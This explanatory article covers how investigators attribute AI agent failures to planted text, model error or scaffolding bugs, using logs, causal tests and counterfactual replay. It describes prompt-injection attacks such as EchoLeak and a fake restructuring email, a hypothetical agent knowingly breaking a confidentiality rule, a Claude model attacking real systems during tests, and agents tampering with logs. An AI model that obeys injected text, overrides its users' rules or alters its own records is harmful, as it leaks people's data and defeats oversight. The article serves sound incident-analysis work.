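# Attributing AI agent failures to adversarial input, model error or scaffolding faults

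## Three kinds of cause and why they are hard to separate

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. A language model on its own only produces text, but one connected to a mailbox, a code repository or a payment system can send emails, change programs and move money. Attributing an agent's failure means finding which cause or causes produced it. There are three kinds: somebody planted text to manipulate the agent, the model made a bad choice, or the surrounding software (the scaffold) failed. These are easy to define but hard to tell apart, mostly because of how an agent works.

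### One step of an agent

At each step, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far. The model reads the prompt and writes a continuation. This often begins with a chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes the action) and ends with a tool call, a few lines in a fixed format that name a tool and the values to pass to it. The tool call has no effect until the scaffold recognises it, checks that its own settings permit the action, and executes it. The scaffold then adds the result to the prompt as text and calls the model again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this loop runs until the model signals that it has finished and writes a reply to the user (InfoQ, 2026).

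The prompt therefore grows as the agent works. OpenAI points out in its account of the Codex loop that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and that every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once. So the scaffold must also manage what stays in the prompt. Late in a long task, the model is reading a prompt composed by the scaffold, and much of the wording may come from web pages, shared files and incoming mail written by strangers.

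The transcript records all this step by step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says each step should contain the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action executed, and what the environment returned. Proposed and executed actions need separate entries because the model proposes an action and the scaffold executes it.

Adversarial input usually arrives in the text that tools return, though it can also be in a stored memory or a tool description. Model error arises in the model's choice of action. Scaffolding faults can arise at any other step, when the scaffold assembles the prompt, checks the tool call, executes it or passes back the result. But planted text can reach the model, and the model's choices can take effect, only through the scaffold, so a harmful action involves the scaffold whatever caused it.

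### Adversarial input, model error and scaffolding fault

In an imaginary example, an agent handles email for a small firm's office manager. It can search mail, look up addresses and send messages with attachments. One morning, an outsider turns out to have the firm's confidential contracts.

Adversarial input is text or data that someone places in the agent's view to change what it does. Here, a stranger has sent the firm a message that includes, among ordinary sentences, a request for the agent to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. The agent reads the message while sorting the mail and complies. This is a prompt injection, which is adversarial input that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction. Adversarial input can also mislead the agent without giving it an instruction. For example, a forged notice that the firm's lawyer has a new address would also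 lead the agent to send the contracts to the wrong place.

Prompt injection is possible because language models have no built-in division between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by marking part of a query as data, which the database engine will never execute. A language model instead predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training can make a model favour its user's instructions over a stranger's, but David C expects this to lower the risk without ever removing it.

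Model error is a harmful choice by the model given what it was shown. It may be an honest mistake, as when the manager asks the agent to send the contracts to a colleague and the agent picks an outside client with the same first name, though the address book clearly shows who works where. The error may also be misaligned, meaning it comes from a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. Suppose the manager wants a quick quote from a supplier and has a standing rule that contracts stay inside the firm. The agent notes the rule in its chain of thought, reasons that the supplier will answer faster if it has the contracts, and attaches them.

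*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system making a mistake does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper defines "knowing" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and even a sincere belief, instilled by training, that some harmful action is good. The distinction affects the remedy. Ordinary testing helps considerably against mistakes, but for misalignment Shah and colleagues would also treat the model as an untrusted insider. Yet the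 outward acts can be identical, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what the model knew, which is the hardest kind to get.

A scaffolding fault is a bug, a wrong setting or a missing safeguard in the scaffold. In the mailbox example, the lookup tool returns an out-of-date entry for the colleague, and the model sends the contracts to the address it received. Anyone reading the same prompt would have done the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that looks incompetent from outside but fails to correct a bug because not all of the error messages reach it.

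All of these stories look the same to the manager, who sees that the contracts are gone and that the agent sent them. The moment of harm also doesn't show where the failure began. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads an injected demand for a refund, decides to grant it, and then issues the money. The paper calls it a category error to blame the final step, since that step only carried out a decision already made. The gap between a bad decision and its visible effect can be much longer than this. Huo and colleagues describe runs in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50.

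Memory can also let an input from one task cause a failure in a much later one. If a planted sentence entered the mailbox agent's stored notes weeks before the leak, investigators will find no suspicious message from the day of the leak, and the agent will seem to have leaked the data unprompted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of this confusion, in which poisoned shared memory looked like model misalignment. The confusion leads operators to retrain the model when they should quarantine the memory.

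### But-for causes

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test suits machines that behave the same way every time, but an agent given the same prompt can leak data in one run and refuse in the next. For outcomes that depend on chance, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a looser condition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). A factor is a cause if the harm would have had a much lower chance of happening without it. For example, a person who turns up a dial and so makes a bomb likely to explode has caused the explosion, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

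For agents, the definition of cause has to be loose enough to include inputs that don't produce the failure on every run. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email poses as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, tells the assistant that it is fully authorised to process employee profiles, and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular request from the user. When such an attack succeeds, the email is a cause of the leak even though the agent might well have ignored it on a second run, so a single rerun without a leak does not rule the email out as a cause.

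Even after allowing for chance, two difficulties remain. One is that several factors may each be necessary for a failure. In the example of the stranger's message, the contracts would not have leaked if the message had never arrived, if the model had ignored the request, or if the scaffold had refused to send attachments to unknown addresses. The planted text, the model's weakness and the broad permission are therefore all but-for causes of the same leak. Successful injections normally combine causes in this way. OpenAI's security engineers describe an attack as needing both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Ezell and colleagues, whose framework sorts incident factors into system, context and cognitive error, likewise describe a single injection both as malicious text on a web page and as poor filtering by the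 system.

An investigator often cannot attribute a failure to the attack, the model or the scaffold alone, because more than one of them contributed. Some recent tools allow for this. *AgentAudit* (2026) presents a testing framework that reports a primary cause along with any secondary ones. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents that learn from their failures, labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause, so that the model does not learn to work around a broken tool.

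The model's weakness belongs in the finding when a better-trained model would probably have refused to comply, because the weakness then made a difference. Susceptibility does vary. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. There is still a fair objection to counting the weakness as a cause every time. If no model can reliably separate instructions from data, the weakness explains a leak about as well as oxygen explains a fire. David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable" fits this objection, as does his advice to put the main effort into safeguards outside the model.

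The other difficulty is redundancy, where two factors are each sufficient for the failure. Suppose two strangers each plant a request for the contracts, and either message alone would have made the agent send them. The agent would still have sent the contracts if one message were removed, so by the but-for test neither message caused the leak, which is absurd. The same problem arises in law when two fires join and burn down a house, each large enough to do it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the best-known repair, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). A factor counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the harm, even if another such set was also present. Each fire passes this test, and so does each message. If the agent had already sent the contracts before it opened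 the second message, only the first would count as a cause.

An investigator therefore cannot rule out a suspected cause just because the harm recurs after that cause is removed. The investigator also has to remove the other suspected causes, in combination.

### Cause, fix and blame

A but-for test counts too many factors as causes. Even the invention of email is a but-for cause of the leak. People who speak of "the" cause have picked one factor from many, and they pick on different grounds. The psychologist Alicke describes three grounds that the philosopher Joel Feinberg named in 1970 as the lantern, the handle and the stain. People using the lantern criterion pick the abnormal factor that made the difference. Those using the handle criterion pick a factor someone can change, and those using the stain criterion pick a factor that involves fault. Arguments about agent failures often fail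 to distinguish these grounds.

What counts as abnormal depends on what the speaker takes for granted, so two people can agree on every fact about the leak and still name different causes. An engineer who considers hostile email normal will name the broad permission, while a manager who considers the permission normal will name the attacker.

Economists of law argue that liability should sometimes fall on whoever can prevent a harm at least cost, even if someone else caused it. In the mailbox example, the cheapest fix is probably to narrow the agent's permission. OpenAI notes that a successful attack on its browser agent can in principle do damage as broad as the agent's own powers, so narrowing those powers limits the damage whatever the attacker writes. This does not show that the permission was the sole cause, or that whoever set it deserves most of the blame. When a company announces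 that it has changed a setting after a failure, the change is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a way of measuring responsibility and blame that he developed with Hana Chockler. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before changing that factor alone would prevent the harm. Each of the two redundant messages scores 1/2, because one must first remove the other. The planted text, the weak model and the broad permission in the single-message case each score 1. Degrees of responsibility therefore need not add up to one, so this method does not support verdicts such as "70 per cent the model's fault". Degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given the information they had before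 they acted. A developer who had read warnings about injection and left the permission open is more to blame than one who had no way of knowing the risk.

Choosing a single main cause is partly a judgment about who is responsible, and some legal theorists go further and hold that calling something "the cause" is only another way of calling someone responsible. But whether the agent would have sent out the contracts without the stranger's message is a question of fact, and people can sometimes test it by running the agent again with one thing changed.

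### Partial evidence

That test needs a good record and a working copy of the agent, and investigators often lack one or the other. Sometimes nobody has logged the full prompt, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no inputs or outputs. Outside investigators also can't use logs that the company keeps private.

An intruder with the agent's permissions may also be able to edit or delete logs, and so may the agent if its tools can write to where the logs are stored. Even without tampering, a log can differ from what the model saw. When a long history outgrows the model's input limit, many scaffolds replace it with a summary (context compaction), so a log of the original messages no longer matches the model's input.

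Investigators may be unable to rerun the model that failed. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing an incident can require the same model version and runtime environment, and developers replace both. A newer model that behaves well on the old prompt shows little about the one that failed. When a safeguard was missing, no rerun of the model can settle whether the safeguard would have worked. If the scaffold had asked the manager to confirm the message, the manager might have read it or just clicked "yes". Courts have struggled with the same question about a sailor who drowned after someone had destroyed the life preserver, because it is hard to prove that anybody would have thrown it in time.

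Finally, the model's own chain of thought is often the best clue to why an agent acted, but the same model produces it, and it can leave out or misstate what drove the choice. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude had attacked real systems during security tests, apparently believing they were simulated. In September, after closer study, Anthropic regretted having made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on Claude's own account.

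## The records an investigator needs: a 2025 proposal

How far an investigator can narrow down the cause of a failure depends on what was recorded before it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., August 2025) proposes which records to keep by matching each possible cause of an incident to the information that would help an investigator test for it.

### Roots in accident investigation

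The method comes from the study of human factors, which explains accidents by how people perceive, decide and act within an organisation. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels. The lowest is the unsafe act, such as a pilot's skill error. Above it are the preconditions for the act, then poor supervision, then the organisation's processes. An investigator who stops at the pilot's error will miss what made it likely.

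Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain of causes but replace the four levels with three groups: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The first two give rise to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm in the chain. None of the three groups specifically covers how a company supervises its agents, which is a real weakness compared with the aviation scheme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, urges insurers to push for incident reports that cover all three groups. It also recommends that investigators ask whether the operator used the agent for a job it wasn't designed for, and notes that aviation inquiries almost always examine decisions about maintenance and training.

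### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

System factors are the features an agent brings to every task: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold. One bad system factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. Users saw strange new behavior in both cases, though the first probably came from training and the second from the prompt. A dated log of changes is the quickest way to trace such behavior to its cause.

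Contextual factors are specific to a task and cover how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead, and the customer sees the worse answer but not its cause. Ezell and colleagues also put prompt injection in this group, listing it with paywalls and outdated web pages as a problem with the agent's information.

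Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. The framework divides them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A coding agent adding Stripe payments to a website might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation). It might not grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding), or it might build its own card form when Stripe's ready-made one is safer (decision-making). It might also choose the right approach but leave out the error handling (action). Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe visible flaws and suggest hypotheses, without assuming that agents think as people do.

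These groups do not match the division into adversarial input, model error and scaffolding fault. Injection is a contextual factor, and a model error is a cognitive error plus whatever in training produced it. Scaffolding faults fall into two groups. In the mailbox example, a filter that misses hostile mail is a system factor, while an address tool that returns an old entry is a contextual one. Honest and misaligned errors share a group, because an agent that overlooks a fact and one that manipulates a customer into a purchase have both failed at the intended task. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and advise analysts to pick whichever one best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for prevention, but the easiest problem to fix may not be the one that caused the failure.

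### Matching records to causes

The core of the proposal is a table that marks which kinds of information help to identify which group of causes. In condensed form it looks like this:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, logs of scaffold components, system documents and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
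| The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, settings and access to the system (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table treats each record separately, which understates how much the records depend on one another. User prompts and web pages have no mark under cognitive errors, yet an investigator needs the page to tell whether a model misread it.

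Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should include in an incident report and what it should only keep on file. The report would include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings that aren't sensitive and a description of each tool. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Investigators could request these records if the case were serious enough, and might examine the model itself on the company's premises.

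EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025, allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal private data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the attacker's text was necessary for the failure and that the scaffold had stopped neither the input nor the output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request, a failure of understanding, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, a failure of decision-making. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need the model's reasoning, the email and the intermediate prompts.

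In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to extend the list of records to cover attacks. They would also record every read and write to the agent's memory, so that investigators can find tampering. For agents that pass work to one another, the records would also include the messages between agents, the points where one component trusts another, and the identity behind each tool call. An agent may act with a user's own access rights or under a separate account, and without knowing which, investigators can't tell whether a permission was stolen or carelessly granted.

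### Causes that look alike when a record is missing

A gap in the records usually leaves two particular explanations standing, and which two depends on the gap.

| Missing record | What investigators cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model saw | Injection and model error |
| Either the proposed or the executed command | Model error and scaffolding fault |
| Model version, settings and permissions | Any causes that only a replay could separate |
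| Tool results and error messages | A bad choice and a reasonable choice based on bad data |
| The model's reasoning | An honest mistake and a misaligned act |
| The history of memory writes | An old injection and an unprompted model error |

The exact text an agent received can be hard to recover. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' inputs in benchmark tests to the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. There may therefore be no single party that holds the whole prompt. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that planted text may also be present only while the agent runs. If the attacker removes it from a web page afterwards, an investigator who visits the page will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the model acted unprompted.

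An investigator needs both the command the model proposed and the command that ran. Suppose a model proposes to empty a temporary folder, and the scaffold fills in the folder's name from a settings file. The entry in the file is blank, so the command that runs empties the whole disk. An investigator who has only the executed command will blame the model for a reckless deletion, while one who has only the proposed command will see a harmless request and no explanation for the loss. Comparing the two shows that the fault arose when the scaffold filled in the name.

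The same confusion occurs on a larger scale. In August and early September 2025, users noticed that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the decline to bugs in the infrastructure that served the models, which a log with the right model name would not have revealed. In 2026 the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also dropped. InfoQ (2026) attributes that drop to three changes in the product around the model, including a limit on how much the agent wrote. Anthropic's internal evaluations had caught none of the three. Kirgis and colleagues found the same pattern in published benchmark studies, where anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model. Errors in tool use accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some studies,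 and adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10 per cent.

Investigators cannot rebuild the agent that failed without knowing its version and settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed, which can be reused to make the same output more likely. Investigators also need a record of the agent's permissions, because if the agent could send mail to anyone on the day of a leak, a copy that can't will behave differently.

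### Weighing incomplete evidence

An investigator with gaps in the record can still say how far a new finding should shift the probability of each cause. In this invented example, an agent has leaked a file. Based on similar failures, the investigator starts with probabilities of 0.5 for model error, 0.3 for a scaffolding fault and 0.2 for injection. The investigator then finds suspicious text in a document the agent had retrieved. The chance of finding such text is 0.9 if an injection caused the leak. It is 0.1 under either of the other causes, because some documents contain such text without affecting the agent. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability (the prior) by the chance of the finding under that cause (the likelihood), then divides by the total, here 0.26.

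| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Scaffolding fault | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Injection | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Injection was the least likely explanation and is now the most likely, but there is still a nearly one in three chance that something else caused the failure. The result depends heavily on how common suspicious text is. If half of all the documents this agent reads contained suspicious text, the likelihood of finding it under either of the other two causes would be 0.5, and the probability of injection would rise to only 0.31. An investigator should therefore check what the agent read on days when nothing went wrong.

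The same arithmetic shows how much a complete log helps when a search finds nothing. If the log holds everything the model saw, the likelihood of an empty search is 0.1 under injection and 0.9 under each of the other two causes, so the probability of injection falls to about 0.03. If the log holds a random half of the text, a search would find suspicious text only half as often whatever the cause. The likelihoods rise to 0.55 and 0.95, and the probability of injection is about 0.13. An investigator who rules out an attack after an empty search is therefore more than four times as likely to be wrong if half the log is missing.

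These calculations assume that exactly one of the three causes produced the failure and that the list of causes is complete. Real injections usually combine several causes, which violates the first assumption. A more accurate calculation would assign a prior to each of the seven possible combinations, but few investigators have the data for that. A result of 0.69 therefore justifies investigating the planted text further, but it doesn't rule out the model or the permissions as causes. Finding the text also doesn't prove that it changed what the agent did.

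### What tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for recording what software does and has drafted conventions for generative AI. Each operation, such as one call to a model or one use of a tool, produces a timed entry with named fields, called a "span". According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, GitHub's Copilot in the VS Code editor, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can already export some telemetry in these formats.

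OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. For a model call, the type of operation and the provider are required. The name of the requested model is required if available, and the seed is required if the request included one. The temperature, the number of tokens and the model that answered are recommended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version where these exist.

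Almost all the data that would distinguish an injection from a model error is "opt-in", including the messages the model received, its output, the system instructions, the documents it retrieved, the values it passed to a tool and the tool's results. Under the conventions, recording tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user asks for them. Commercial and open-source products follow this default. Grafana Labs captures only the model, token usage, tool names and timing from coding agents by default, and Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* describes content capture as off by default.

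With those defaults, an investigator of the mailbox leak would learn which model called the email tool and when, but not the recipient, the attachment or the stranger's message. A developer who turns content on gets much more, and can compare proposed and executed commands. The model's output contains the tool call as the model wrote it, the tool's span can hold the values the software passed on, and an identifier links the two.

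The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Wang adds that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, so even a full trace may lack the record most directly relevant to misalignment.

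### The costs of full logging

OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and outputs by default because they often contain personal data and take up a lot of space. Privacy rules can also restrict who may store or read them.

Privacy controls can limit investigations even inside the company that built the model. When Anthropic investigated infrastructure bugs in 2025, its controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company wrote in its postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), that this protects users but kept engineers from examining the "problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". To address privacy concerns, Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that is extended when an incident needs study or when the agent handles something risky, such as purchases. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs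 for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days is short for an attack that works through memory, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

Storage grows quickly because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the full prompts total about 20 million tokens, while the additions total 200,000. Storing only the additions saves 99 per cent of the space, but an investigator can then reconstruct the exact prompts only if the record also includes the scaffold's rules for assembling and shortening the history. OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems keep the content in separate storage, with its own access controls,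 and put only a reference in the trace.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle, since a full log can expose a company's system prompt and the design of its safeguards. Pustozerova and colleagues even consider an attacker who causes an incident just to force the victim to disclose such material in a report. They propose separating the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, with different levels of detail for the public, for reproduction and for a court. This addresses most of the concern about secrecy, which is about who may read the logs. It does less for privacy, because personal data can leak from any store, even one that few people can access.

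Finally, complete records are of little use if the agent can change them, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident involved altered transcripts. Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage. In practice, that means a separate system should write the log, using credentials the agent doesn't hold. An attacker who knows what the system records can still try to design an attack that leaves nothing unusual in the log. Pustozerova and colleagues list the completeness of incident reports as an unsolved problem.

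## Running the agent again with one thing changed

Even a complete record shows only what the agent did. To find out what it would have done if something had been different, investigators can use counterfactual replay. They restore the agent to an earlier point in the run, change one thing, and let it continue. Because an agent can act differently each time it runs, they let it continue from that point many times with the change and many times without it, then compare how often the harm occurs.

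### The procedure

To find out why the mailbox agent sent a firm's contracts to a stranger, an investigator first has to restore the agent's state from before the leak. That state consists of the exact prompt, the mailbox, the files, the agent's stored notes and its permissions.

It is easy to leave something that affects the run out of a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Every copy passed the usual check, which compares digital fingerprints of the saved data. Yet 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original run when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The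 saved data did not include the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once they restored this too, all 24 runs matched. Copies of the same state had agreed with one another even before this fix, so only comparing them with the original run could reveal the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend replaying the agent with nothing changed and reporting how closely it matches the original.

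Next, the investigator chooses a branching point, the step from which the agent decides afresh. To test the effect of the stranger's message, the investigator must branch before the agent reads it. Branching much earlier wastes computing time and adds chance variation. When nobody knows which step matters, the number of replays can grow quickly. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes software that predicts from the record which events are worth replaying. On unfamiliar kinds of traces, the software's best version found 93 per cent of the high-effect events within its first five picks.

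The investigator then changes one factor. They delete the request from the stranger's message to test the planted text, swap in another model to test the model, or repair the scaffold to test the scaffold. Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the agent, so a careful investigator also runs a version with harmless text of the same length. The text's label matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving identical wrong claims between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory changed how often models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who pastes the text of an email into the user's request has therefore changed two things at once.

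Finally, the investigator lets the agent continue many times from each version and grades every run by the same rule, such as whether a contract left the firm. *Causal Agent Replay* recommends fixed rules over a second model as judge, because a judge adds its own errors. The effect of the factor is the difference between the harm rates with and without it. The original run can't serve as the baseline because it is only one of the many ways the unchanged agent might have acted.

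### An example with three factors

In this invented example, the investigator suspects three factors: the injection, a model that resists injections poorly, and the lack of a step asking the manager to confirm outgoing attachments. Each factor can be present or absent, so the investigator runs 100 replays of each of the eight combinations.

| Injection | Weak model | Missing confirmation | Replays that leaked |
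|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 1% |
| No | Yes | No | 2% |
| No | No | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60% |

The injection, the weak model and the missing confirmation step each cause few leaks alone, but together they produce a leak in 60 per cent of replays. Removing the injection lowers that rate by 56 percentage points, replacing the weak model lowers it by 40, and adding the confirmation step lowers it by 57. These reductions sum to 153 points, far more than the original 60, because most of the leaks needed more than one factor, and removing any one of those factors prevents them.

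The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, investigators start with no factors present, add them one at a time, and record how much each one raises the harm rate. These increases depend on the order in which the factors are added, so investigators average each factor's increase over every possible order. Three factors have six possible orders.

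| Order of adding | Injection | Weak model | Missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, model, confirmation | 1 | 2 | 57 |
| Injection, confirmation, model | 1 | 40 | 19 |
| Model, injection, confirmation | 1 | 2 | 57 |
| Model, confirmation, injection | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmation, injection, model | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Confirmation, model, injection | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **22.5** | **15** | **22.5** |

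The averages sum to exactly 60, but they don't predict the effect of a fix. Adding the confirmation step would prevent 57 points of harm, not 22.5. A leak that needed all three factors can't be attributed to just one, so the averages also don't mean that the injection caused 22.5 of every 60 leaks and the other factors caused the rest. Equal shares don't imply equal blame, because the stranger meant to steal the contracts, while whoever built the scaffold may only have been careless.

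The shares also depend on how the investigator lists the factors. Suppose the scaffold lacked both a confirmation step and a list of approved addresses, and either one would have kept leaks as low as the confirmation step does in the table. If the investigator counts these as two factors, each gets 16 points, so the scaffold's total share rises from 22.5 to 32, while the injection's falls to about 16 and the model's to about 12, even though the agent is the same. An investigator who reports Shapley shares should therefore also publish the eight harm rates. The rates are more useful for choosing a fix, and they show anyone who prefers a different list of factors how the shares were calculated.

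Researchers have tested scaffold changes in every combination, though mostly to study performance. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) did this by replacing modules such as planning and reflection, then divided credit among them. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, including reflection, a prompt that tells the agent to evaluate its own work after each step. On a question-answering test, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score of a small Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised that of a larger Llama model from 0.369 to 0.441. A component's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

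The scaffold can change a model's safety just as much. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an automated attack succeeded on 2 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38 to 60 per cent when the same model ran inside an agent scaffold.

### How many replays are enough

A harm rate from a sample of replays is an estimate. For a rate *p* measured over *n* replays, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60 leaks in 100 replays, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many replays.

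The large effects in the example far exceed this uncertainty. The 56-point drop from removing the injection has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 40-point drop from replacing the model has one of about 12. The Shapley shares have margins of about 4 points. But 100 replays are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent, so the investigator shouldn't conclude that the injection alone is less dangerous than the injection with a weak model behind a confirmation step.

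A short series of replays without harm can badly mislead investigators. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 20 replays is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. This chance is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so 20 clean replays don't rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent, which would still be a serious problem for an agent that handles thousands of messages a day, takes about 300 clean replays.

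An agent's results can vary widely between runs even when nothing is changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. One agent solved 52.9 per cent of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 per cent on all five, so it both succeeded and failed on more than a third of them. Someone who replayed one of those failures once with a small change, and saw it succeed, could easily have credited the change, even though the agent had also solved the same problem without it.

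The same problem affects methods that try several corrections and keep the best. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. It counts the step as responsible if any of the corrections leads to success. If a rerun has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even when the correction has no effect, ten reruns have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success. An investigator needs to compare the results with those from the same number of reruns without a correction.

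Testing every combination also takes many more replays as factors are added. At 100 replays per combination, three factors need 800 replays, but ten factors have 1,024 combinations and need more than 100,000. *Causal Agent Replay* reduces the number of replays by randomly sampling the possible orders, and applies the method to steps of a run instead of outside factors. In an artificial test where harm required two bad steps, it gave them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

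### Systems that record and replay agents

Replay systems save the results of model and tool calls so that an investigator can hold parts of a run fixed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records each point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to go next. Its "cut-point replay" lets the developer choose which of these points run live with new code, and supplies recorded results for the others.

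In one of their six test incidents, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The replay reuses the model's recorded order and runs a repaired trading tool, which blocks the sale. This shows, without sampling the model again, that the repair would have stopped that order. It cannot show whether the model would then have found another way to place the order. That requires running the model live from that point. All six incidents use simulated models, so they test the replay mechanism but not its accuracy with real models. Recording adds little delay, about 23 microseconds per recorded point.

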